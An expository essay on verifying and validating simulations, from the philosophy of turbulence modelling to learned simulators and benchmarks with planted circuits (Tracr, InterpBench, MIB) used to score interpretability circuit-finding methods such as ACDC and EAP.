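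### What should take the blame?

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. In *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, Jebeile and Ardourel review a dispute among philosophers about whether simulations have a special form of this problem. When a simulation disagrees with measurements, the fault may lie in the physical model or in the approximations that made it computable. When it agrees, errors in the two may have cancelled out. Verification ought to solve the problem by checking the approximations first.

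The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that physicists can usually keep verification and validation apart. He argues that scientists working with complex non-linear models can rarely show mathematically that their results are close to the exact solution of their original equations. Simulation results are instead "sanctioned all at once", in Winsberg's phrase: scientists use theory, mathematics, physical intuition and known measurements to show that the model and the numerical method together are reliable enough for the purpose.

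This is a fair description of an everyday large-eddy simulation. Running at Δ = 4h takes more computation than the engineer has available, so agreement with experiment supports the subgrid model, scheme and grid only as a package. The description fits Rumsey's work poorly, because two codes converged on the same answer there without using experimental data. Even in LES, Meyers and colleagues measured the two errors separately, so the usual obstacle is the amount of computation required. But errors that cancel in a box of decaying turbulence may not cancel around a wing, and Geurts warns that it is hard to predict whether they will.

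Johannes Lenhard argues that adjustable parameters prevent scientists from first verifying a simulation and only then asking whether it fits the world. A model makes no definite prediction until scientists assign values to its parameters, so they have to choose the values before they can verify anything, and they want good values from the start. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that scientists do go back and forth between verification and validation, but that once they have fixed the values, they can do both again, with separate arguments for each.

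The Smagorinsky length shows what is right in both positions. An engineer could tune ℓ on a coarse grid, freeze it, and then refine the grid, as Jebeile and Ardourel's reply would allow. The numerical error would shrink, but the agreement with the data might get worse, as it did in the box. If so, the separate checks would have shown that the earlier agreement came partly from cancellation. But the tuned value would also depend on the grid as well as the model, as one would expect from Lenhard's argument, and the engineer would have to tune it again.

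Margaret Morrison thinks Winsberg overstates the problem. She argues that past numerical failures do not show that numerical methods are inherently unreliable, and that verification is a structured set of checks, including manufactured solutions for the code and error estimates for particular runs. Jebeile and Ardourel add two properties that mathematicians can establish before anyone runs the program. A scheme is consistent if its arithmetic approaches the original equations as the cells and time steps shrink, and stable if the computed values stay within a fixed bound. Lax proved that a consistent scheme for a linear problem converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable.

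The equations of fluid flow are nonlinear, so turbulence researchers cannot simply apply Lax's theorem. In *Analysis of Numerical Errors in Large Eddy Simulation*, John and Layton ask whether anyone can prove error bounds for the simplest common LES model that depend on the size of the eddies of interest but not on the Reynolds number, which is higher for more turbulent flows. Even a proof of convergence would describe what happens as h shrinks towards zero, and most LES users stop long before that. Morrison concedes that discretisation errors are especially hard to estimate. Her reply therefore works better for code verification, where programmers can run manufactured tests on an LES program with Δ held fixed, than for estimating the numerical error in one computationally demanding run.

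Jebeile and Ardourel side with Morrison for some domains and with Winsberg for others. Their main evidence is the growing use of formal methods, which apply logic to prove that software has a stated property. One tool proved that the 132,000-line main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 would never have a run-time error. Baugh and Altuntas used another on ADCIRC, a model of hurricane storm surges, to check properties of its mesh, such as whether a single point is ever the only connection between two parts. In a 2017 survey by Padilla and colleagues, 21.2% of respondents verified their models formally and 35.8% by systematic trial and error. Formal verification was more common in defence, healthcare and business than in science and engineering. Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that verification and validation range from separable to entangled, depending on the domain and especially on whether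 safety is at stake. Winsberg conceded in 2018 that the framework more or less applies in some engineering contexts, such as simulations for the safety of the nuclear stockpile.

Formal methods are a good answer to M1 + E1 when E1 is a programming mistake. But proving a program correct would not change its numerical error on 32³ cells, and a properly connected mesh can still be too coarse. The domain also seems too broad a category, since aerospace engineers use both RANS and LES. The turbulence examples suggest that engineers can keep the two checks apart when they can hold the equations fixed while refining the grid, and have enough computing power to refine it until the numerical error is small.

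Pronskikh (2014), in *Computer modeling and simulation*, tries to separate verification from validation by assigning them to different activities. He assigns verification to modelling, the construction of mathematical models of elementary processes, and validation to simulation, in which scientists combine those models into composite systems and experiment with them numerically. In a later article, *Computer Modeling and Simulation* (2019), Pronskikh recommends on this basis that scientists not alter a verified model during validation and that they simulate the same target with two or more different models.

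The ban on alterations would stop an engineer from retuning ℓ to match an experiment and then citing the match as validation. But it is hard to follow in ordinary LES, because changing the grid also changes the model. Using several models helps if their errors are independent. Two subgrid models that run on the same grid with the same scheme share much of their numerical error, so they may agree and both be wrong. Rumsey's method, running one model in two codes, is better for finding coding errors. Rumsey recommends that independent groups do the testing, so that they are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

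### Learned simulators

Designers of neural-network subgrid models have to decide whether the network should correct for numerical error. The obvious way to train the network is to have it predict the correct τ, computed from a simulation of all the eddies. Bae and Lozano-Durán doubt that this produces robust models, because it ignores the numerical errors that build up during a run.

Researchers can instead train the network while it runs inside the solver, so that it learns to compensate for the scheme as well. *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence* (2026) takes this approach and describes the subgrid model, the model of flow near the wall and the numerical scheme as "not separable". Suriyanarayanan, Chakraborty and Maulik (2026), in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*, get a similar effect with less computation.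 They run a coarse simulation and continually push it towards a more accurate one with a force proportional to the difference between the two. They record this difference and train a network to predict it from the coarse flow alone. The force compensates for both the missing eddies and the errors of the scheme.

A network trained to correct one scheme may not suit another. When Suriyanarayanan and colleagues trained a network on a single scheme, it corrected too little with a scheme that damps the flow more and too much with one that damps it less. They therefore trained one network on several schemes and gave it the scheme in use as an input. *Neural network-based closure models for large-eddy simulations with explicit filtering* (2024) instead tries to restore the separation between verification and validation by using a separate filter to control the scheme's damping, which can otherwise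 hide the faults of a subgrid model. In theory, this should make a network easier to move between solvers.

Other learned simulators replace the solver altogether. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) offers 16 recommendations for such models and discusses a network that predicts a glacier's speed from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The network learns from the output of a conventional simulation. Its error depends on the training data, the network's size and how well the training went, so refining a grid is no longer the way to test the network.

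Jakeman and colleagues identify three obstacles to a convergence test for these models. Most neural networks have no known rate at which their error should fall, and there is no general rule for how to enlarge a network as the data grow. Training also often gets stuck in a suboptimal solution, so the error stops falling. For some simpler methods, such as Gaussian processes, the rate is known from theory and the usual kind of test is feasible. Jakeman and colleagues recommend running convergence tests on the other models anyway and reporting the results.

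Jakeman and colleagues also keep a form of planted solution. The tester gives a model random parameters, uses it to generate artificial data, trains a new model on those data, and compares the new model's parameters or predictions with those of the original. Predictions are the safer comparison for a neural network, because swapping two of its internal units changes the parameters without changing the output. They advise testers to repeat the training with different data samples, random seeds and starting points, and to measure the error on data not used in training.

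For solution verification, they recommend the same sensitivity checks on realistic benchmarks, using the network size and amount of data intended for actual use. The current practice of scoring one trained model on held-out data is not enough, because it does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger network.

The planted test is weaker for a learned model than for a conventional solver. When a solver misses its predicted order of accuracy, the fault is usually in the code and occasionally in the theory. If a learned model fails to reproduce the model that generated its data, the code may be wrong, but the tester may also have used too little data, or the training may have stopped at a poor solution.

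## How do you build a network whose algorithm is known?

The planted test for learned simulators compares predictions, so the tester doesn't need to know how the simulator arrives at them. But to score an interpretability method, researchers need a network whose internal steps they already know. One way is to write the algorithm as a program and translate it into weights without any training. Another is to train an ordinary network while forcing chosen parts to play the roles the algorithm gives them.

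### From a program to weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on sequences, such as the input tokens or their positions. Elementwise operations change each entry independently of the others, as an MLP does. Two other operations together move information between positions, as an attention head does. First, `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition. Then `aggregate` averages a value over the selected positions.

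This program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. The input "x a x" gives:

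| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are fixed. It then uses a library of hand-designed parts to build an MLP or attention head for each operation, and places these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer.

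For the program above, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's layers alternate between attention and MLPs, starting with attention. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program has nothing to average until it has marked the x's. The first MLP reads each token and writes a 1 or a 0 into the `is_x` dimension. The second attention layer has one head, which averages these marks. At the third position of "x a x", it gives each of the three positions a weight of almost exactly 1/3, because Tracr scales the attention scores so that selected positions share the weight equally and the rest get practically none. The weighted sum of the marks is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The head writes this into `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP does nothing.

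The correct circuit therefore contains one MLP and one head, and a circuit finder that returns the first attention layer has made a mistake.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and none of its features overlap, so you can check whether the network has marked a token as an "x" by printing one number. Ordinary training rarely produces networks with these properties, and a method might do well on compiled networks only because it exploits them. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, the step in which language models rescale the residual stream before each layer. RASP cannot express a head that makes a word somewhat more or less likely, as the heads in the indirect-object circuit do.

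Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". The meaning of a failure is less clear. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret those compiled by Tracr, so compiled networks are good for testing methods, though not for developing them. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack, in which case it would fail the test and still be useful.

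The algorithms may be less artificial than the weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, extracting programs from small transformers they had trained on algorithmic tasks. They often recovered a simple RASP program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

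Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They placed a matrix W between the stream and every layer, so that each layer reads and writes through it, and trained W while freezing all the other weights. The loss has two parts:

loss = error in the output + Σ over layers (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

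The first part keeps the answers right, and the second is supposed to keep the steps the same. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8, the compression dropped the tokens that the program doesn't need, such as "a". `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, but the codes for position overlapped, so the compression had produced some superposition of the kind researchers expect in trained networks.

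Compression can change a network's algorithm, although it keeps all the heads and MLPs, even those that Gupta and colleagues note were entirely zero. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a network that sorts numbers by computing a target position for each one. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original has a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. The program no longer described exactly what the network did, even though the loss had penalised differences in layer outputs.

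### Newer compilers

Writing RASP programs by hand is slow, which limited the supply of test networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo could write only 57 of the 101 programs in their test set, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. They therefore wrote many programs themselves. They compared every program with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, then ran the compiled transformer on the same inputs to check for compiler faults.

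Current language models can write a network's weights without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply without running any code, and the network played well. Two models then independently translated the network into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an agent write and revise transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks. All the transformers reached 100% accuracy, and a fresh session could rebuild an equally accurate network from a description of at most 200 words.

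Researchers could now have as many test networks as they want, but these networks still differ from trained ones. Only about 4% of the weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, while ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero. Astra also needs a task that a program can solve. When Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. They suggest testing interpretability methods on Astra's networks, but say that somebody still has to show that these networks are relevant to normally trained ones. Compilers in general have a similar limit. *ALTA* (2024), which describes a compiler for transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, acknowledges that the compiler's output covers only a small part of the space of possible weights.

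Another recent approach is to compile a program into a working language model. Modern models normalise the residual stream, often leave out the constant terms in their MLPs, and encode positions differently from Tracr, so Tracr's parts would not work in them. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, designed parts that do and used them to add exact arithmetic to two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, without training. On six-digit problems, the models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes compiling a small trained network into a larger one, and mentions projects that have compiled a processor and a file system. Compiling a trained network is less useful for testing interpretability methods, because the tester would know where the network is but not what algorithm it runs.

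A tool that looks for Sah's circuit has to find it among billions of ordinary weights, which is much closer to the real task than searching a Tracr model. But Sah gave the arithmetic more than a thousand new dimensions of its own, so the tool never has to separate the circuit from features that share its dimensions. Sah added them because making room among the existing dimensions would have damaged the model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a language model to learn three RASP algorithms without adding a separate block of weights. They could then read the programs' variables from part of its residual stream.

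### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Training a network to give the right answers does not determine how it gets them. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One tests the pair jointly, and the other combines separate tests for the previous and the current letter. The compiled programs agree at every position on all 30 sequences of up to four a's and b's. A network trained only to copy their outputs could learn either algorithm or neither.

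Interchange intervention training adds a requirement about the inside of the network. It uses interchange interventions, another name for activation patching, to swap internal values between inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The intended algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables and then combines them. The network has two hidden units:

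h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. If h₁ is replaced during a run on (0, 1) with its value from (1, 0), which is 0.45, the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and the network answers "false". The same swap in the algorithm makes both variables 1, so the answer should be "true". The swap fails because each unit also depends slightly on the other's input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, and a single training step on one of them corrected all six.

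To train on such swaps, the researcher first decides which part of the network should hold each variable of the algorithm. The training then minimises

L = Σ over b, s of Loss( I(A, b, s, V), I(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here A is the algorithm, N is the network, V is a variable of the algorithm, and Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to it. I(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on input b when V is set to the value it takes on input s. The loss penalises the network whenever a swap affects it differently from the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, every such swap has the same effect in both. They wanted networks that generalise better, and Gupta and colleagues later used the technique to build test cases.

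### Work done outside the circuit

Training never swaps anything in the parts of the network that no variable was assigned to, so the loss doesn't penalize those parts for affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the intended circuit. The network can be perfectly accurate and pass every swap at that node while the other two nodes still affect the answer.

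For example, suppose the circuit's node, A, computes only 2x + 2. A later node, B, works out x from A's output and adds it to the result. The third node is idle. When x = 1, A gives 4 and B adds 1, so the answer is 5, which is correct. If we replace A's output with 12, its value for x = 5, B adds 5 and the answer is 17, which is what the algorithm gives for x = 5. The loss is zero, and the answer key would list only A, although B does part of the computation. A circuit finder that correctly returned B would be marked down for it.

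Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a second loss:

L(strict) = Σ over b, s of Loss( y(b), I(N, b, s, U) )

U is a part of the network outside the circuit, and y(b) is the correct answer for input b. Replacing U's value with its value from another input should not change the answer. In the example, running the network on x = 1 with B's value from x = 5 gives 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 5, so the strictness loss would push B to stop contributing.

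B could still contribute a constant. If A computed 3x and B always added 2, swapping B's output between inputs would change nothing, and the loss would be zero.

Gupta and colleagues used this training to build InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr network compiled from a RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The last model follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, compared with Tracr's usual one or two, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Each head in the Tracr network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. Training combined the two losses above with an ordinary loss on the answers, and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics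 processor.

### Checking the answer key

A compiled network follows its program by construction, much as a manufactured solution satisfies its equations by algebra, though the builders do not draw this comparison. A trained network follows its intended algorithm only to the extent that training succeeded, so the builders have to check that it does before using it to score interpretability methods.

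Gupta and colleagues first counted how often swaps had the intended effect on inputs set aside for validation. In the 16 models they studied most closely, swaps inside the circuit always changed the output as the algorithm predicts, and swaps outside it never changed the correct answer. Many of the other models fell slightly short of 100%. A perfect score is good evidence that each head and MLP plays its assigned role on inputs of this kind. It doesn't show how a head carries out that role, because the training didn't constrain the steps inside a head. The check also uses the same kind of swap as the training, so the networks might have learned to pass it without following the algorithm in other respects.

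Testing with a different intervention is a more independent check. When Gupta and colleagues replaced single components with their average activations, components outside the circuit had almost no effect, and the worst case changed 9% of outputs. When they replaced components with zero, no outside component had any effect in half of the 16 models, and the largest effect in six others was about 11%. The remaining two models calculate fractions, and one of them is the trained version of the x-counting program. Setting an outside component to zero changed up to 43% of outputs in that model and up to 100% in the other.

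Constant contributions can explain this difference. If B always adds 2, replacing its output with its average changes nothing, but setting its output to zero removes the 2. On this reading, the outside components supply a fixed background, and the circuit still performs all the computation that depends on the input. Gupta and colleagues mention the common view that zero ablation is unreliable, but they accept that the result may mean their circuits are not entirely true.

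Their results for averaging every outside component at once are harder to explain away. Accuracy in the 14 models that choose between categories then ranged from 63% to 100%, and the lowest score came from a program that just copies its input. In the x-counting model, where the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and only 84% stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues warn that ablating many components together can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. But if the outside components were constant, averaging them should have made little difference. They probably vary with the input in ways that are too small to notice one at a time or that cancel out. The same test defines faithfulness, so a circuit finder that returned exactly the circuit in the answer key could get a poor faithfulness score.

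The original strictness loss swaps only one outside component at a time, so a network can still have such joint effects and backups like those in GPT-2 small. To discourage backups in the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random set of outside components together, including each with a 50% chance.

### Do the networks look trained?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with same-sized networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the x-counting task, they compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They also ran a circuit finder called ACDC on each network at various thresholds, replaced the activations of the parts it rejected with their averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy. The last column shows how closely these accuracies tracked those of the ordinary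 networks, averaged over five tasks.

| Type of network | Divergence from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with the strictness loss | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of trained network look far more ordinary than the compiled one. But networks trained without the strictness loss score at least as realistically as the strict ones, even though components outside the circuit often affect their output. A realistic score is therefore no evidence that the answer key is right. A histogram of weights is a weak test of realism, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the algorithm but leave the histogram unchanged. The correlation is more informative about how a network behaves under ablation, but it depends on one circuit finder and a few small tasks.

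The strict networks also have unusually small gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small internal changes. This is possibly because training continued until both kinds of swap succeeded every time, and it could disadvantage methods that rely on gradients. Each model also performs only one task, which Gupta and colleagues say leaves too few features to show superposition. The training therefore avoids the mostly zero weights of compiled networks but doesn't produce the overlap that makes trained networks hard to read.

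The technique doesn't work for every program. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 programs from TracrBench. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one other program took too long to compile, which left eight. A benchmark built this way therefore contains only algorithms that a transformer can learn through this training.

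Tan and colleagues also examined 84 of the models in InterpBench. One was defective, and 48 others each had the same circuit as one of eight models that they kept. The circuits probably repeat because many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as doubling or squaring it, and Tracr turns any such function into one MLP. A circuit finder that succeeds on one of these models will probably succeed on the rest, so the benchmark's 86 models provide fewer than 86 independent tests.

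## Do circuit-finding methods that recover built-in circuits also do best on trained models?

Only some of them do. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues ran ten methods both on a small network with a planted circuit and on trained language models. The method with the best average on the trained models tied for sixth on the planted one. Another method did worse than random guessing on the planted network but came first on GPT-2 small.

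### How the methods choose edges

A network with n edges contains 2ⁿ possible circuits, usually too many to test individually. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) instead tests edges one at a time, starting at the output and working backwards. It replaces the signal an edge carries with the signal from another input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the replacement in place. Otherwise it restores the edge, and the restored edges form the circuit. If two edges do the same job, ACDC misses the first one it tests, because replacing that edge's signal changes nothing while the second edge still works. It then keeps the second, which has become essential.

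Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep. It gives each node an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask, which controls how much of the node's contribution gets through. The network's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

error in the output + λ × total of the masks

The second term favours small circuits, and a larger λ makes them smaller. An edge-level version of the method puts a mask on every edge instead.

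Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching without doing it. Suppose an edge carries the value a on the original input and a′ on the other one, and m measures how well the network does the task. EAP multiplies the change in the value by the slope of m:

estimated effect = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Running the network once on each input and computing the slopes once gives an estimate for every edge, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each edge.

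The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between a and a′. Suppose m = 3a² − 2a³, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both a = 0 and a = 1. If the edge carries 1 on the original input and 0 on the other, patching it lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at a = 1 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. With points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the average is 0.96, close to the true effect. One version of EAP-IG blends the activations in each layer separately. A faster version blends only the inputs, and the network computes everything after them.

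### Scoring a ranking of edges

All these methods have a setting that controls the circuit's size, and comparing them at only one setting could be unfair. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all settings. The curve plots the share of true edges in the circuit against the share of false edges in it as the circuit grows.

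The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a network has two true edges, A and B, and three false ones, C, D and E, and a method ranks them A, C, B, D, E. A ranks above all three false edges, and B ranks above D and E but below C. The method therefore orders five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

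A method can have a high AUROC and still recover a poor circuit if true edges are rare. In a network with 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, an AUROC of 0.9 means that, on average, 100 false edges rank above each true edge.

### ACDC leads on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models of InterpBench. The table gives the chance that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from another method, counting ties as half.

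| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Plain EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain EAP. Its lead over edge-level probing was tiny, and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when comparing ten pairs of methods. Gupta and colleagues say EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference among 16 models doesn't show that there is none. Every method except plain EAP beat ACDC on one network, which checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

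The result for node-level probing was new. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, had found the two methods about level on a small number of tasks. But they had scored them mostly against circuits worked out by hand, which are doubtful answer keys. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching the first MLP changes the answer to the indirect-object task 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues left this MLP out of their circuit because they did not study it, so a method that correctly returned it would have lost points.

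Gupta and colleagues noticed unusually small gradients in their networks and suggest that these made probing and plain EAP do badly, but they did not test this explanation. If their training caused the small gradients, part of the ranking of methods reflects how they planted the circuits.

If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the edges would keep their order and the AUROC would not change, so the gradients must have shrunk unevenly, as in the example of the S-shaped curve. The loss they used may have contributed to this. For classification tasks, they ran EAP with cross-entropy, whose slope approaches zero as the probability the network gives the right answer approaches one. The estimates would then depend mostly on the few inputs where that probability was lowest.

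The explanation fits probing less well, because the edge-level version also uses gradients and came close to ACDC's results. Node-level probing had a separate handicap because it returns only nodes. Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as part of its circuit whenever both ends were, so the method couldn't exclude an incorrect edge between two correct nodes.

Plain EAP looked much better in a later test on the same 16 models and InterpBench's indirect-object model. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the edges that each method wrongly included or left out. Plain EAP made 3.61 errors per network and EAP-IG made 2.98, mostly missed edges. This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the error count is based on a single circuit per network, while AUROC is based on the whole ranking. Someone who wanted a single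 circuit would lose little accuracy by using plain EAP instead of EAP-IG.

Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, made 3.16 errors without patching anything. It only records activations and uses regression to find which components predict which others. The strictness loss may have made the circuit easier to find this way by discouraging computation outside it. Ordinary training has no such loss, so regression may pick up more irrelevant relationships in networks trained that way.

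### The same methods on both kinds of network

Mueller and colleagues could compute an AUROC only for MIB's one planted network, which performs the indirect-object task. For the trained models they had to use faithfulness, a score that equals 1 when a circuit matches the full model. They measured it for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and summarised the results in two ways.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. They differ when a circuit outperforms the model. Suppose some components raise the model's preference for the right answer by 5 and others lower it by 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the helpful components has a faithfulness of 5/3, or 1.67. This raises CPR, while CMD counts the extra 0.67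 as an error. CMD is therefore closer to what a comparison with an answer key would measure, since components that push against the right answer are also part of how the model works.

The table gives the results for the indirect-object task. Higher is better in the first numeric column, and lower is better in the other two.

| Method | Planted network (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
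|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, patching with the mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching with a learned constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned masks) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
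| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Information flow routes, a method that uses no patching, keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. MIB does not include ACDC, so we cannot tell from these results whether ACDC, the winner on InterpBench, also does well on trained models.

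Mueller and colleagues don't calculate how well the rankings agree, but the table allows it. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Leaving out the random baseline gives these values:

| Rankings compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted network and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
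| Planted network and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 small and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the planted network is a better predictor of their ranking on Qwen than their ranking on GPT-2 is. But this result depends on exact patching, which was the best method on GPT-2 and the second-worst on Qwen. Without it, the rankings on the two trained models are very similar to each other and much less similar to the ranking on the planted network.

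These numbers are rough. With only ten methods, several of them variants of one another, even a correlation of 0.65 is borderline evidence of a relationship. The AUROC scores come from a single network on which random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods may not reflect a real difference.

Some conclusions carry over from the planted network to the trained models. On this task, EAP-IG with blended activations was best on the planted network and at or near the top on both trained models, while node attribution patching did badly on all three. But EAP-IG with blended activations did not lead on every task. When Llama-3.1 8B answered the harder set of school science questions, the method had a CMD of 0.37, worse than plain EAP's 0.18. EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average over all the trained models, although it scored only 0.71 on the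 planted one.

### Is a planted network a worst case?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in its small networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This is plausible because each network does only one task and has few features that could overlap. They also found that ACDC usually scored at least as well on networks compiled by Tracr as on the more realistic ones in InterpBench. If realism makes circuits harder to find, circuits in large language models should be even harder to find.

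However, their explanation for plain EAP's poor results, that the gradients are unusually small, counts against the claim. Small gradients would make the planted networks harder than trained ones for any method that relies on gradients. Such a method could then fail on InterpBench because of a difficulty that ordinary models don't have.

MIB supports this objection. On Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.01 on both the indirect-object task and arithmetic, which matched or nearly matched the best of the other methods. It also did respectably on MIB's planted network, with an AUROC of 0.73. This may be because Mueller and colleagues measured performance there by the difference between two logits, whose slope need not vanish when a network is confident. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, but it found very faithful circuits in Llama-3.1 8B, which is much larger than any model in InterpBench,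 though far from the most advanced.

Exact patching scored 0.28 on the planted network and had the best CMD on GPT-2. This looks like an even clearer counterexample, but the 0.28 is hard to interpret. Plain EAP only approximates exact patching, so it is odd that EAP did so much better. Mueller and colleagues point out that exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and that it tests each edge separately and can miss joint effects. Fewer examples should make a ranking noisier and move its score towards 0.5, but a score of 0.28 means the order was partly backwards. The run may have had some other problem, such as how it treated edges with negative effects.

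### Faithfulness is not an answer key

The rankings could disagree for two reasons. A method may work better on one kind of network than on the other, or it may find the true circuit equally well in both, and faithfulness may be a poor measure of that.

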